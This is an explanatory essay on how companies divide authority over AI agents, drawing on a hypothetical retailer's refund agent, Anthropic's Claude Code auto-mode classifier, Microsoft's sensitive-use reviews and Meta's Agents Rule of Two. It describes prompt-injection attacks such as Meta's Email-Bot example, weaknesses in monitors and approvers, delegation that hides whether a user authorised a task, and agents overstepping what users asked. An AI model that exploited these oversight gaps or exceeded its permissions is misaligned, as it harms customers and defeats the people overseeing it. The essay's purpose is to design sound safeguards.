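# Dividing authority over AI agents between product teams and company-wide safety groups

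## Four decisions about agents, and why one team cannot take them all

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, an agent can issue a refund, rather than just explain how to get one as a chatbot would. An *agent product* is any product that uses an agent, whether to send mail, edit code or move money.

A company with one agent product can leave every question about the agent to the team that built it. By the time the company has forty, this no longer works, because the products share customers, credentials and payment systems, and a serious failure in any of them affects the whole company. The company then needs an owner for each of four decisions: what each agent's actions mean, which safety rules bind every product, who may grant exceptions to those rules, and who may stop an agent that is doing damage. A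 *decision right* is the recognised power of a named role to make one of these decisions.

### One refund agent

Imagine an online retailer with 40 agent products. One handles refund requests. Its agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and, if the claim seems valid, calls a tool that issues a refund.

That call appears on the screen as one line of text with an order number and an amount, but it moves money to a customer's card, changes the stock record and, once the bank has settled it, leaves the company no way to pull the money back. The *action semantics* of the refund are its effects, its limits, whether anyone can reverse it, and what permission it needs. Calls with nearly identical text can have very different effects. For example, a refund of $80 to the card that paid and a refund of $80 to a bank account added ten minutes ago may differ in a single field.

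Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the same gap with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The company's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, describes a mode in which a second AI model, a classifier, checks risky actions so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact, so if the agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the commands inside.

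A *product invariant* is a condition that must hold whatever one product's agent does. For the refund agent, the obvious one is that the refunds on a payment never add up to more than the payment. For a payment *p* and refunds *r₁* to *rₙ*, this means *r₁* + … + *rₙ* ≤ *p*. Checking each refund separately isn't enough, because two $50 refunds on an $80 payment would both pass and the customer would receive $100. The natural place to enforce the invariant is the payment service, in ordinary code outside the model, so that it holds even when a customer has persuaded the model to refund too much.

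The *safety floor* is the minimum set of rules that every agent product in the company must follow and that no product team can weaken. The retailer's floor might require a log entry for every outward action, forbid agents to change their own permissions, and require a person to confirm any payment above $500. The *central safety team* maintains the floor and does not answer to the product teams. Claude Code's default block rules are a partial counterpart. There are more than twenty, and they cover actions such as disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings.

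Sometimes a floor rule blocks a sensible action. Say a warehouse burns down and 3,000 expensive orders need refunds by the weekend. The refund team asks to raise the $500 limit to $1,500 for those orders only, for 72 hours. If someone with the decision right agrees, they grant an *exception*, or waiver, which is a recorded, limited permission to depart from the floor. The team may have to support its request with a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

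Finally, a *circuit breaker* stops a class of agent actions, an agent or a whole product at once. The retailer's payment service might refuse all further refund calls once the hourly total passes five times its usual level. In Claude Code, a small circuit breaker stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the user decides how to proceed. If no user is present, the process ends. *Restart authority*, the decision right to let stopped activity resume, is harder to assign than the authority to stop it, because by then every minute of delay is costing somebody money.

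### What each group knows, and what earns it credit

The product team knows the refund agent best. Its engineers know that gift-card purchases are refunded differently from credit-card ones, and which customers write angrily about good orders. They earn credit for what customers get and how soon they get it. Amazon, for example, revised its role guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. Customer results are a better target than AI use, but they are a poor gauge of rare harm, since a refund agent can produce excellent results for eleven months and then fail badly over one weekend.

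The central safety team sees more of the company's products than a product team does, but knows each one in less detail. It can recognise a failure from one product when it turns up in another, but it probably knows nothing about the specifics of a product such as gift cards. People blame it for incidents and seldom thank it for launches, so it will tend to forbid too much.

Security engineers are familiar with attackers, stolen credentials and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or an email to hijack the agent that reads it. But much of what goes wrong with agents involves no intruder. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and does more than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, someone has injected instructions, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned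 its classifier to the first two, of which it had examples from internal testing. A security team that measures itself by intrusions could meet its targets even if the refund agent gave away money while trying to be helpful.

Compliance staff know what the law requires and what an auditor will ask for. According to guidance on change approval from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, compliance managers typically need evidence that someone authorised every change. A signature provides that evidence even if the signer did not read the change, and a group rewarded for clean audits has little reason to check whether they did.

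That leaves incident response, the people on call when something breaks. They know the live state of the systems and how to shut things off, and they look good when outages are short. But they may not know, as the product team does, that stopping the refund agent halfway through a batch leaves 400 customers with cancelled orders and no refund.

If the retailer gives all four decisions to its product teams, the people who stand to gain most from a launch will decide when to make exceptions to their own rules. Giving all four to the central safety team means that people who have never handled a gift-card refund will define what a refund does. We need the evidence from real companies to decide how this retailer should divide the decisions, though arithmetic alone rules out one popular shortcut.

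### The cost of approving everything

The shortcut is to have a person approve every action that reaches outside the company, such as a refund, an email or an order change. Suppose each of the 40 products takes 50,000 such actions a day, or two million in total. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to open the case, see what the agent is about to do and decide.

Reviewing two million actions a day at two minutes each would take about 66,700 hours, or some 8,300 reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks. Because the agents also work weekends, the retailer would need to employ about 11,700 reviewers, each working five days a week. Cutting the review to ten seconds would reduce the number needed each day to about 700, but each would then decide 2,880 cases a day, and it is hard to believe that anyone could give each one real thought.

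If the company sends only 0.1% of actions to people, they have 2,000 to review each day, which takes about 67 hours and needs eight or nine reviewers. The other 1,998,000 go ahead without human review, so safety depends mainly on how the company chooses the 0.1%. Suppose 200 of the two million daily actions are seriously harmful. If the company picks its 2,000 at random, reviewers will see one harmful action every five days, on average. If it picks them by a good rule (new bank account, unusual amount, third refund this month), the same number of reviewers might see most of the 200 each day. Whoever writes that rule therefore holds much of the power that approval seemed to give the reviewers.

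A good rule is also hard to write. Anthropic's classifier, a serious attempt, runs a fast filter designed to err toward blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. At the retailer's volume, even a 0.4% rate would produce about 8,000 false alarms a day, four times what the eight or nine reviewers can read. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. These rates come from programmers at one AI company, and 52 cases is a small sample, so the rates for refunds could differ. Still, the results suggest that 0.1% is a tight budget.

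Claude Code avoids the staffing problem by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, rather than to a person, with an instruction to find a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. Similarly, a refund agent could offer the customer store credit while a doubtful refund is on hold.

### What approvals are worth in bulk

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that 8,300 reviewers would catch the bad actions. Some evidence on whether they would comes from Claude Code, which customers use, but nearly all of it is from Anthropic, which was arguing for its own alternative.

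Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic said in its earlier post that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. It is more telling that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

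The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them for approval. Some of those rejections will be a matter of taste (a programmer may reject a safe plan because it is ugly), but the figure shows that people exercise judgement when the questions are larger and less frequent.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

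That decline matters most for the retailer. A reviewer who takes two minutes per action reaches the fiftieth after an hour and forty minutes, with 190 left that day. There are good reasons not to apply the 5% directly to these reviewers. The testers were there to code and had no stake in the machine they were protecting, while the retailer's reviewers would have no other job and could get training and planted test cases to keep them alert. They would probably do better, but Anthropic's data gives little reason to think they would do well enough to justify 8,300 salaries.

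Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the gap. Even if people should not approve every action, there is still a case for approving some, and Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure.

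### Approval by outsiders

Older evidence comes from the approval of software changes. Many companies send each proposed change to a senior manager or to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, to test whether such approval helps. It grouped their organisations by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organisation required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Those who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group.

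The 2.6 deserves some suspicion. Two of the four measures are about speed, and a queue for approval slows releases almost by definition, so part of the result is close to built in. What bears on safety is the failure rate taken alone, and there DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. It did find support for a way in which approval could make matters worse: more approvals slow the process, teams save up their changes into larger and rarer releases, and larger releases fail more often. (One sentence in the report, read literally, has earlier research linking heavy approval to *lower* failure rates. It is probably a slip. The next paragraph contradicts it, and so does the 2018 book *Accelerate*, in a passage that the software vendor Kosli quotes, which found no correlation.)

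These findings are correlations based on people's own accounts of their workplaces, and the causation could run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases, so failures could lead to approval boards as well as result from them. The data are also seven years old and predate agents. They apply closely to one part of the retailer's problem, because a central safety team that insisted on approving each new version of each agent product would be acting as a change advisory board. They apply less closely to single refunds, because a team can usually roll back a bad release but not a settled payment.

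Other evidence on these boards is more limited. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, reviewed about a million changes at financial firms. According to sysdesign-wiki, an engineering reference site, it found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and that some had not rejected one in all of 2019. The wiki's conclusion that such a board filters nothing goes a little far, because a team that expects questions may fix its change beforehand. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that good change management in general is strongly associated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board is associated with no improvement, so the problem seems to be that boards review every change.

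DORA's guidance gives two reasons that apply to the retailer. People far removed from a change might not understand its implications, and when every change gets the same treatment, reviewers have no attention left for the ones that need it. DORA recommends that colleagues on the same team review each change, supported by automated tests, and that risky changes be flagged early for extra scrutiny. It reserves the board for coordination between teams and for large trade-offs, such as the one between speed and business risk.

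Amazon's recent outages show how strong the pull toward more approval is after something breaks, and how disputed the facts can be. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a *Financial Times* report about a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which involved an AI coding tool called Kiro. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's reporting, the tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, said that the event affected one service in one region, and confirmed that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. Then in March 2026 its shopping site failed several times. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, passes on a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's sign-off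 for AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day programme under which changes to roughly 335 critical systems needed two reviewers. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Its denial would still be consistent with a two-reviewer rule for every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was involved. NDTV's account also includes some evidence in favour of approval, since internal documents reportedly traced the March 5 outage, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, to a change deployed without the formal approval process. The reported remedy, whatever its exact terms, applied only to a list of critical systems.

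### Harm between products

The company-wide safety group should still have a say over each product team's agent, because teams that judge only their own product can miss harm that several products cause together.

Ordinary automation has produced such failures for years. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program Amazon had designed to make its network more reliable caused many other systems to behave strangely. The resulting surge of traffic cut customers off from some of Amazon's cloud services. The program did not use AI, and a team that examined only its purpose would have found a sensible reliability tool.

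Agents add a further difficulty because they hand work to each other. Anthropic describes this in Claude Code, where a main agent can delegate a task to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if no user asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs one check when the main agent delegates the task, while it can still tell whether the user asked for it, and another when the subagent returns its results.

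At the retailer, different teams may own the agents on either side of such a handoff. Suppose a customer pays $80 for a coat and complains that it never came. The refund agent returns $80 to the card, which satisfies its invariant. The loyalty agent, a separate product, responds to the complaint by granting $80 in store credit, which is within its own limit. A week later the customer disputes the charge with the bank, and a third agent, whose job is to settle small disputes cheaply, concedes another $80. The company has given up $240 on an $80 sale. Each team can show that its agent followed its rules, but no team has a rule that covers the total.

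## Microsoft: a company standard and central review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has had company-wide rules for AI since 2019, when it wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard. This internal policy binds every product team, so it comes close to a safety floor. Product teams mostly apply it themselves, and a central office reviews only certain kinds of use. The fullest recent account of this arrangement is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on September 1. Because Microsoft is describing its own rules, the report is better evidence of what they are than of how well they work.

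### Rules from the centre, work in the divisions

The Office of Responsible AI, the nearest thing Microsoft has to a central safety team, maintains the Standard and runs the central reviews. Over the past year Microsoft rewrote the Standard with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version has core requirements, which apply to every AI model, platform and application, and scenario requirements, which apply only in certain cases, such as to agents or the most capable models. The company can therefore add a rule for agents without changing the rules for everything else. A new chapter covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft uses itself or offers to outside users.

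The product divisions have their own responsible-AI staff, known as champions, who help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. Division-level leaders put policy changes into practice. Above them, a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions holds oversight meetings every quarter. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council.

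Executives who answer for shipping products therefore also help oversee the rules on shipping them. That probably keeps the rules practical, but it leaves the company-wide safety group less independent than the retailer's safety team. Microsoft also has two channels that bypass the divisions. Its responsible-AI leaders regularly meet a committee of the board of directors, and it updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to address concerns about AI.

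### What reaches the centre

Microsoft counts a use of AI as *sensitive* if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities (as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first), cause significant physical or psychological injury (as with safety alerts in a factory), or restrict people's human rights (as with cameras in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble). *Restricted* uses are a separate category. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission explains that the Office defines these in advance and attaches specific limits to them.

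The product team is the first to judge whether its system is a sensitive use. In version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft (2022) told teams to answer prompts in an impact assessment, decide whether their system met the definition of a sensitive use, report it to the Office if it did, and check again at least once a year. Microsoft has since removed some of the judgement from this step. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements that fit the product's level of risk (Meta has also automated part of its risk review). Factual questions are harder to answer misleadingly than a question about whether a use is sensitive, but the people answering them still want to launch the product.

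Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page about an older version of the process, describes how an employee used a central intake tool to submit three uses of facial recognition: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A champion then gathered the facts with the Office and the team involved, worked through a guided assessment of the effects on individuals and society, and looked for past cases whose guidance applied. If there were none, or if the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. Searching past cases reduces the central reviewers' workload because they don't have to answer the same question twice.

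A more recent example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars for office workers. The Sensitive Uses team identified the agent's main risks, including prompt injection, with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

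A review can end with guidance or extra requirements, as it did for Cowork, or with limits on who may use the product. For its synthetic voice service, which can closely imitate a real speaker, Microsoft restricted customer access and defined acceptable uses in advance. The company also says it has declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. After experts pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, Microsoft (2022) decided to look closely at every AI system said to infer people's emotional states.

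From July 2025 to June 2026, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, or about nine a week. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar kinds of autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Over the same period, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 30% of them related to agents.

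A central group can review nine cases a week carefully. But Microsoft does not break the 450 cases down by outcome, so outsiders cannot tell how many it refused, delayed or changed. It may have approved nearly all of them, as the change boards did.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose models it uses in many of its products. In a submission to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that a model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the two companies would be reviewed before its first release or its deployment in a product. It said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

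The following June, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* that the board had not worked that way. According to the story, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

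Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the board had approved it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presents the India test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, then adds that Microsoft denied it had happened.

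Other accounts later backed him up. According to Windows Central, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Journal*'s Keach Hagey, adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. According to the same summary, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one of them.

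In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft initially denied the test, then confirmed it after the *New Yorker* article, though the timing of the confirmation rests on Madhyamam's account alone.

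The reported confirmation covers only which model Microsoft used. The evidence that the board hadn't approved the test comes from Kokotajlo's second-hand account, Hagey's reporting from insiders and the *New Yorker* investigation, which may draw on some of the same people. I think the board probably hadn't approved it, because Microsoft's first denial was wrong on the point it later conceded.

If these accounts are right, the board had formal authority, but Microsoft had the model. Lokmat Times, in an agency story based on a *Journal* report of June 2023, wrote that a select few teams inside Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's technology. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code can run it.) A team with that access can release a model to the public whether or not the board has met, so the board relies on the team to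 come forward, and on somebody noticing if it doesn't. In Kokotajlo's account, the first sign was a chatbot behaving oddly with real users.

More charitably, the Bing team may have seen a small test as less than a release, and Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" suggests that the board was still being set up, even though Microsoft dated its processes to 2021. But a test on members of the public can harm them much as a launch can, so a rule about releases has to state whether it covers tests.

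A company can close this kind of gap by making approval a technical condition of running the model. For example, the hosting service could withhold the model's output from public users until it finds a recorded approval for that use. A team in a hurry would then have to request an exception. Microsoft's 2026 report describes tools that track assessments and route products to requirements, but it does not state that the company's release systems block products whose review is incomplete. A technical condition also would not fix the other failure Kokotajlo alleged, in which the board found out and let the rollout continue.

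### Rules for Microsoft's agents, and tools for everyone else's

Microsoft's own agents are subject to the Standard's scenario requirements and to the company's Security Development Lifecycle, its rules for building secure software. The updated lifecycle covers agent identity, access control, safeguards for memory, logging, reliable shutdown mechanisms and threat modelling, in which engineers work out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. For agents, the threats include misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, and interference between agents, which is the closest of the three to the case of the retailer's $240 coat.

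Microsoft's approach to registration is less clear. The company keeps inventories of its AI models and services, and teams that deploy AI applications record the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry. That step is in the new chapter on other companies' applications, although Microsoft says it follows consistent practices when it deploys its own. In its account of how it builds and uses AI, the company does not mention a rule that every internal agent must have a named owner, or identify who may order a shutdown or grant an exception to the Standard. It may well have such rules, but a company copying the arrangement would have to decide for itself who holds these powers.

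A product can fail to meet even a clear requirement. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a record in the audit log for Microsoft 365, its office software. A separate logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft analysed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the audit log.

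Cowork also needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user already gave it in the original instructions. It works within the user's existing permissions, so it cannot reach files that the user could not open. If the user is a senior employee with broad access, those permissions may not restrict Cowork much, as with the AI tool in Amazon's December outage.

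Microsoft gives more detail about the controls it sells. Entra Agent ID, generally available since April 2026, lets a customer give each agent its own identity, limit its permissions, log its sign-ins and look for "orphaned" agents. Agent 365 lets IT administrators manage a company's agents. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard that Microsoft announced in June, lets a company write fixed checks that run at set points, such as just before an agent uses a tool. Administrators can also block an agent or revoke its access.

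These products are good evidence that Microsoft knows what controls an agent needs, but weaker evidence that every team inside the company uses those controls. They also leave buyers to decide who has authority over their agents. A retailer that bought all three, for example, would still have to decide who may block its refund agent. Microsoft holds customers responsible for setting their own usage policies and making sure that outputs get appropriate review.

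### When a harmless product gains a new action

If the retailer copied Microsoft's three triggers, its refund agent would probably set off none of them, since a mistaken $80 refund doesn't change anyone's legal status, injure anyone or restrict a human right. An agent that only drafted replies to complaints would seem even safer. Suppose its team gave it the refund tool six months after launch. The agent could now move money, but this probably wouldn't set off a trigger either, because the triggers describe uses and harms to people rather than actions, and the use would still be customer service.

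Microsoft seems to apply its triggers more broadly than they are worded. Cowork went to central review because of its agentic capabilities, which none of the three triggers mentions. Copilot's memory, which retains information about users between conversations, also went through a Sensitive Use review. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before formal policy covers them.

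Still, most agents probably do not go through Sensitive Use review. About 30% of nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews involved agents, or roughly 750 releases, compared with 30% of 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about 140. Even if all 140 were among the 750, some 600 would have had only the ordinary review. The two counts may define agents differently, and the ordinary review may be enough for most of them, such as an agent that only searches a help page. But a product that starts in ordinary review needs to move to Sensitive Use review when its agent becomes more powerful.

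Under the 2022 rule, that might not have happened for a year. If the drafting agent gained the refund tool the day after its annual check and issued 50,000 refunds a day, it could issue about 18 million before the next check. Teams could check sooner, and the rewritten Standard requires them to identify which capabilities and uses need further assessment. New features can also go through pre-release review. All of this works only if the team recognises the new tool as a change worth reporting.

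The team might not know about a change. Microsoft's agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. If the retailer's agents used it too, the payments team could add a refund function to a server that the drafting agent already used. Depending on its permissions, the drafting agent might then be able to issue refunds, even though its own team had released nothing.

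A trigger based on permissions could catch both cases. Software can read the list of tools an agent may call, so the retailer could block any new tool that moves money until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer would still need to know the product because, as Microsoft points out in describing its control specification, the same permission can be low-risk in one context and high-risk in another. For example, a tool that grants $20 in store credit needs less scrutiny than one that pays into a new bank account.

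## Meta: automated risk review and a design rule for agents

Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. A central group could not give each one as much attention as Microsoft's reviewers can give to nine sensitive cases a week. In 2025 Meta began moving most of this work to software that relies on what product teams report about their own projects. Later that year it published a design rule for agents that sets one limit for everyone and lets each team choose how to stay within it.

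### Why Meta reviews so much

Meta reviews its products partly because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires it. The FTC put the company, then called Facebook, under a privacy order in 2012 and accused it in 2019 of violating that order. Facebook settled for $5 billion and stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record the outcome. If the change carries a material risk, as a product for children might, the company must also record any known safeguards it decided not to use, and why.

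The order is unusually clear about who is accountable for the programme as a whole. Meta can remove the compliance officers who run it only if most members of a committee of independent directors agree. An outside assessor reports every two years and may not rely mainly on what management says. According to the FTC's statement on the settlement (2019), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company complies, and they face civil and criminal penalties for false certifications.

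But the order does not require a person to carry out each review, which left room for what Meta did next. It also covers only users' personal information, so an agent that refunded too much money would not violate it unless the agent also mishandled someone's data.

### The questionnaire and the instant decision

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. In the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements the project must meet. The team can launch once it has verified for itself that it has met those requirements.

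People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those for which the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and according to NPR, the product teams decide when to ask for it. Decisions about products and data in the European Union stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. The documents also showed that Meta was considering whether to automate reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

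Suppose the retailer's refund team uses such a system and has to state in the questionnaire whether its agent can move money. The team answers no because the agent only submits requests to the payment service. That answer is arguably true, but the payment service pays every valid request automatically. The software assigns the requirements for an agent that cannot move money, the team meets all of them, and the agent goes live with no limit on refunds.

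It is unclear who at Meta would answer for a mistake like this. The company answers to the FTC, and its executives answer for false certifications, but a product manager's wrong answer on a form is very different from a false statement by Zuckerberg. Meta's account of its privacy programme describes everyone in the company as responsible for privacy, and privacy counts in engineers' performance evaluations, but the account does not name a role that must check the team's answers before launch. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* relays reporting by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches. That would probably matter more than the automation, since a reviewer who spotted the wrong answer could not delay the launch.

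### What Meta and its former staff disagree about

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He saw room for automation but thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. A current employee close to the reviews said the reviewers' job was to provide a human view of how things can go wrong, which is hard to get from a form.

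Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex ones, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further and said AI was not making risk decisions at Meta at all, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. He said staff had identified decisions they could write down in advance as rules, such as when a product must delete data, and software now applied those rules. Anything the rules did not cover, or the automated review flagged, went to a person. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, also thought automation could cut duplicated effort if people kept a check on it.

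Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two sides disagree less about how the process works than about what to call it. Meta has a good case for the part he described. If a rule requires a product to delete data within a set time, software will apply it the same way to every team, while human reviewers get tired and differ from each other. Krieger's objection applies to an earlier step, when someone with a launch deadline describes the project, and good rules can't help much if that description is wrong.

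### Fewer reviewers and more scanning

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the *New York Times*. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high-risk and novel products. People Matters reported that a company spokesman said the cuts reflected the programme's maturity.

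Michel Protti, who runs the programme, gives the fullest later account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He describes a system in which AI fills in documents and usually makes a first pass, and experts check its work for accuracy. The system also scans proposals and code while engineers are still building the product. This partly answers Krieger, because the review no longer relies entirely on what the team reports. In the retailer's case, a scan could find the refund agent's link to the payment service regardless of what the team wrote on the form.

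Meta also sends new kinds of product to senior experts and turns their decisions into requirements for later products. This lets the experts cover more products in the same time, much as searching past cases does for Microsoft's reviewers. It also gives product teams a stable rule, so they don't have to argue each case again.

Protti says that the results are clear, but he doesn't give the error rate, the share of decisions that people audit, or the number of launches that the review stopped. If software decided 90% of the 1,800 monthly reviews and got 1% of those 1,620 decisions wrong, it would make about 16 errors a month. Auditors who checked a random 5% of the decisions would find roughly one of those errors, and if they audited after launch, users would already have the product. Such an audit can help improve the rules, but it is a weak protection against an agent whose actions nobody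 can reverse.

Outsiders can see some of this work. The FTC's assessor receives all of Meta's privacy decisions every quarter, and an independent auditor will check a set of youth-safety measures under a settlement with 29 states that a judge approved in August 2026. Meta denied the states' allegations, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The FTC order's future is less certain. The agency accused Meta in 2023 of breaching it and sought to add restrictions, and an appeals court let Meta's challenge go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Mathur-Ashton's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (2026) reports that Meta has since argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The dispute is about who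 may tighten the order, not whether Meta must review its products.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A review process tells a team which requirements apply to its product. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is an example of what a requirement for agents could look like, although Meta presents it as a framework for developers and does not say that it binds Meta's own teams. It deals with prompt injection, which Meta calls an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

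- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A session ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window (the text the model can take into account). An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run on its own. It needs supervision, through either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

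Meta's main example is a mail assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam message with hidden instructions to collect private mail and forward it. The attack needs all three properties, because the agent has to read the attacker's text (A), reach the private mail (B) and send it out (C). If a designer restricts any one of them, the attack fails. The table compares Meta's three designs for Email-Bot with equivalents for the retailer's refund agent, which also starts with all three properties.

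| Restricted property | Mail assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Sees only an order number and a reason that the customer picks from a menu |
| B, sensitive access | Works in a test environment with no private data | Answers general questions, with no access to orders or payments |
| C, outward action | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Proposes a refund, which a person then releases |

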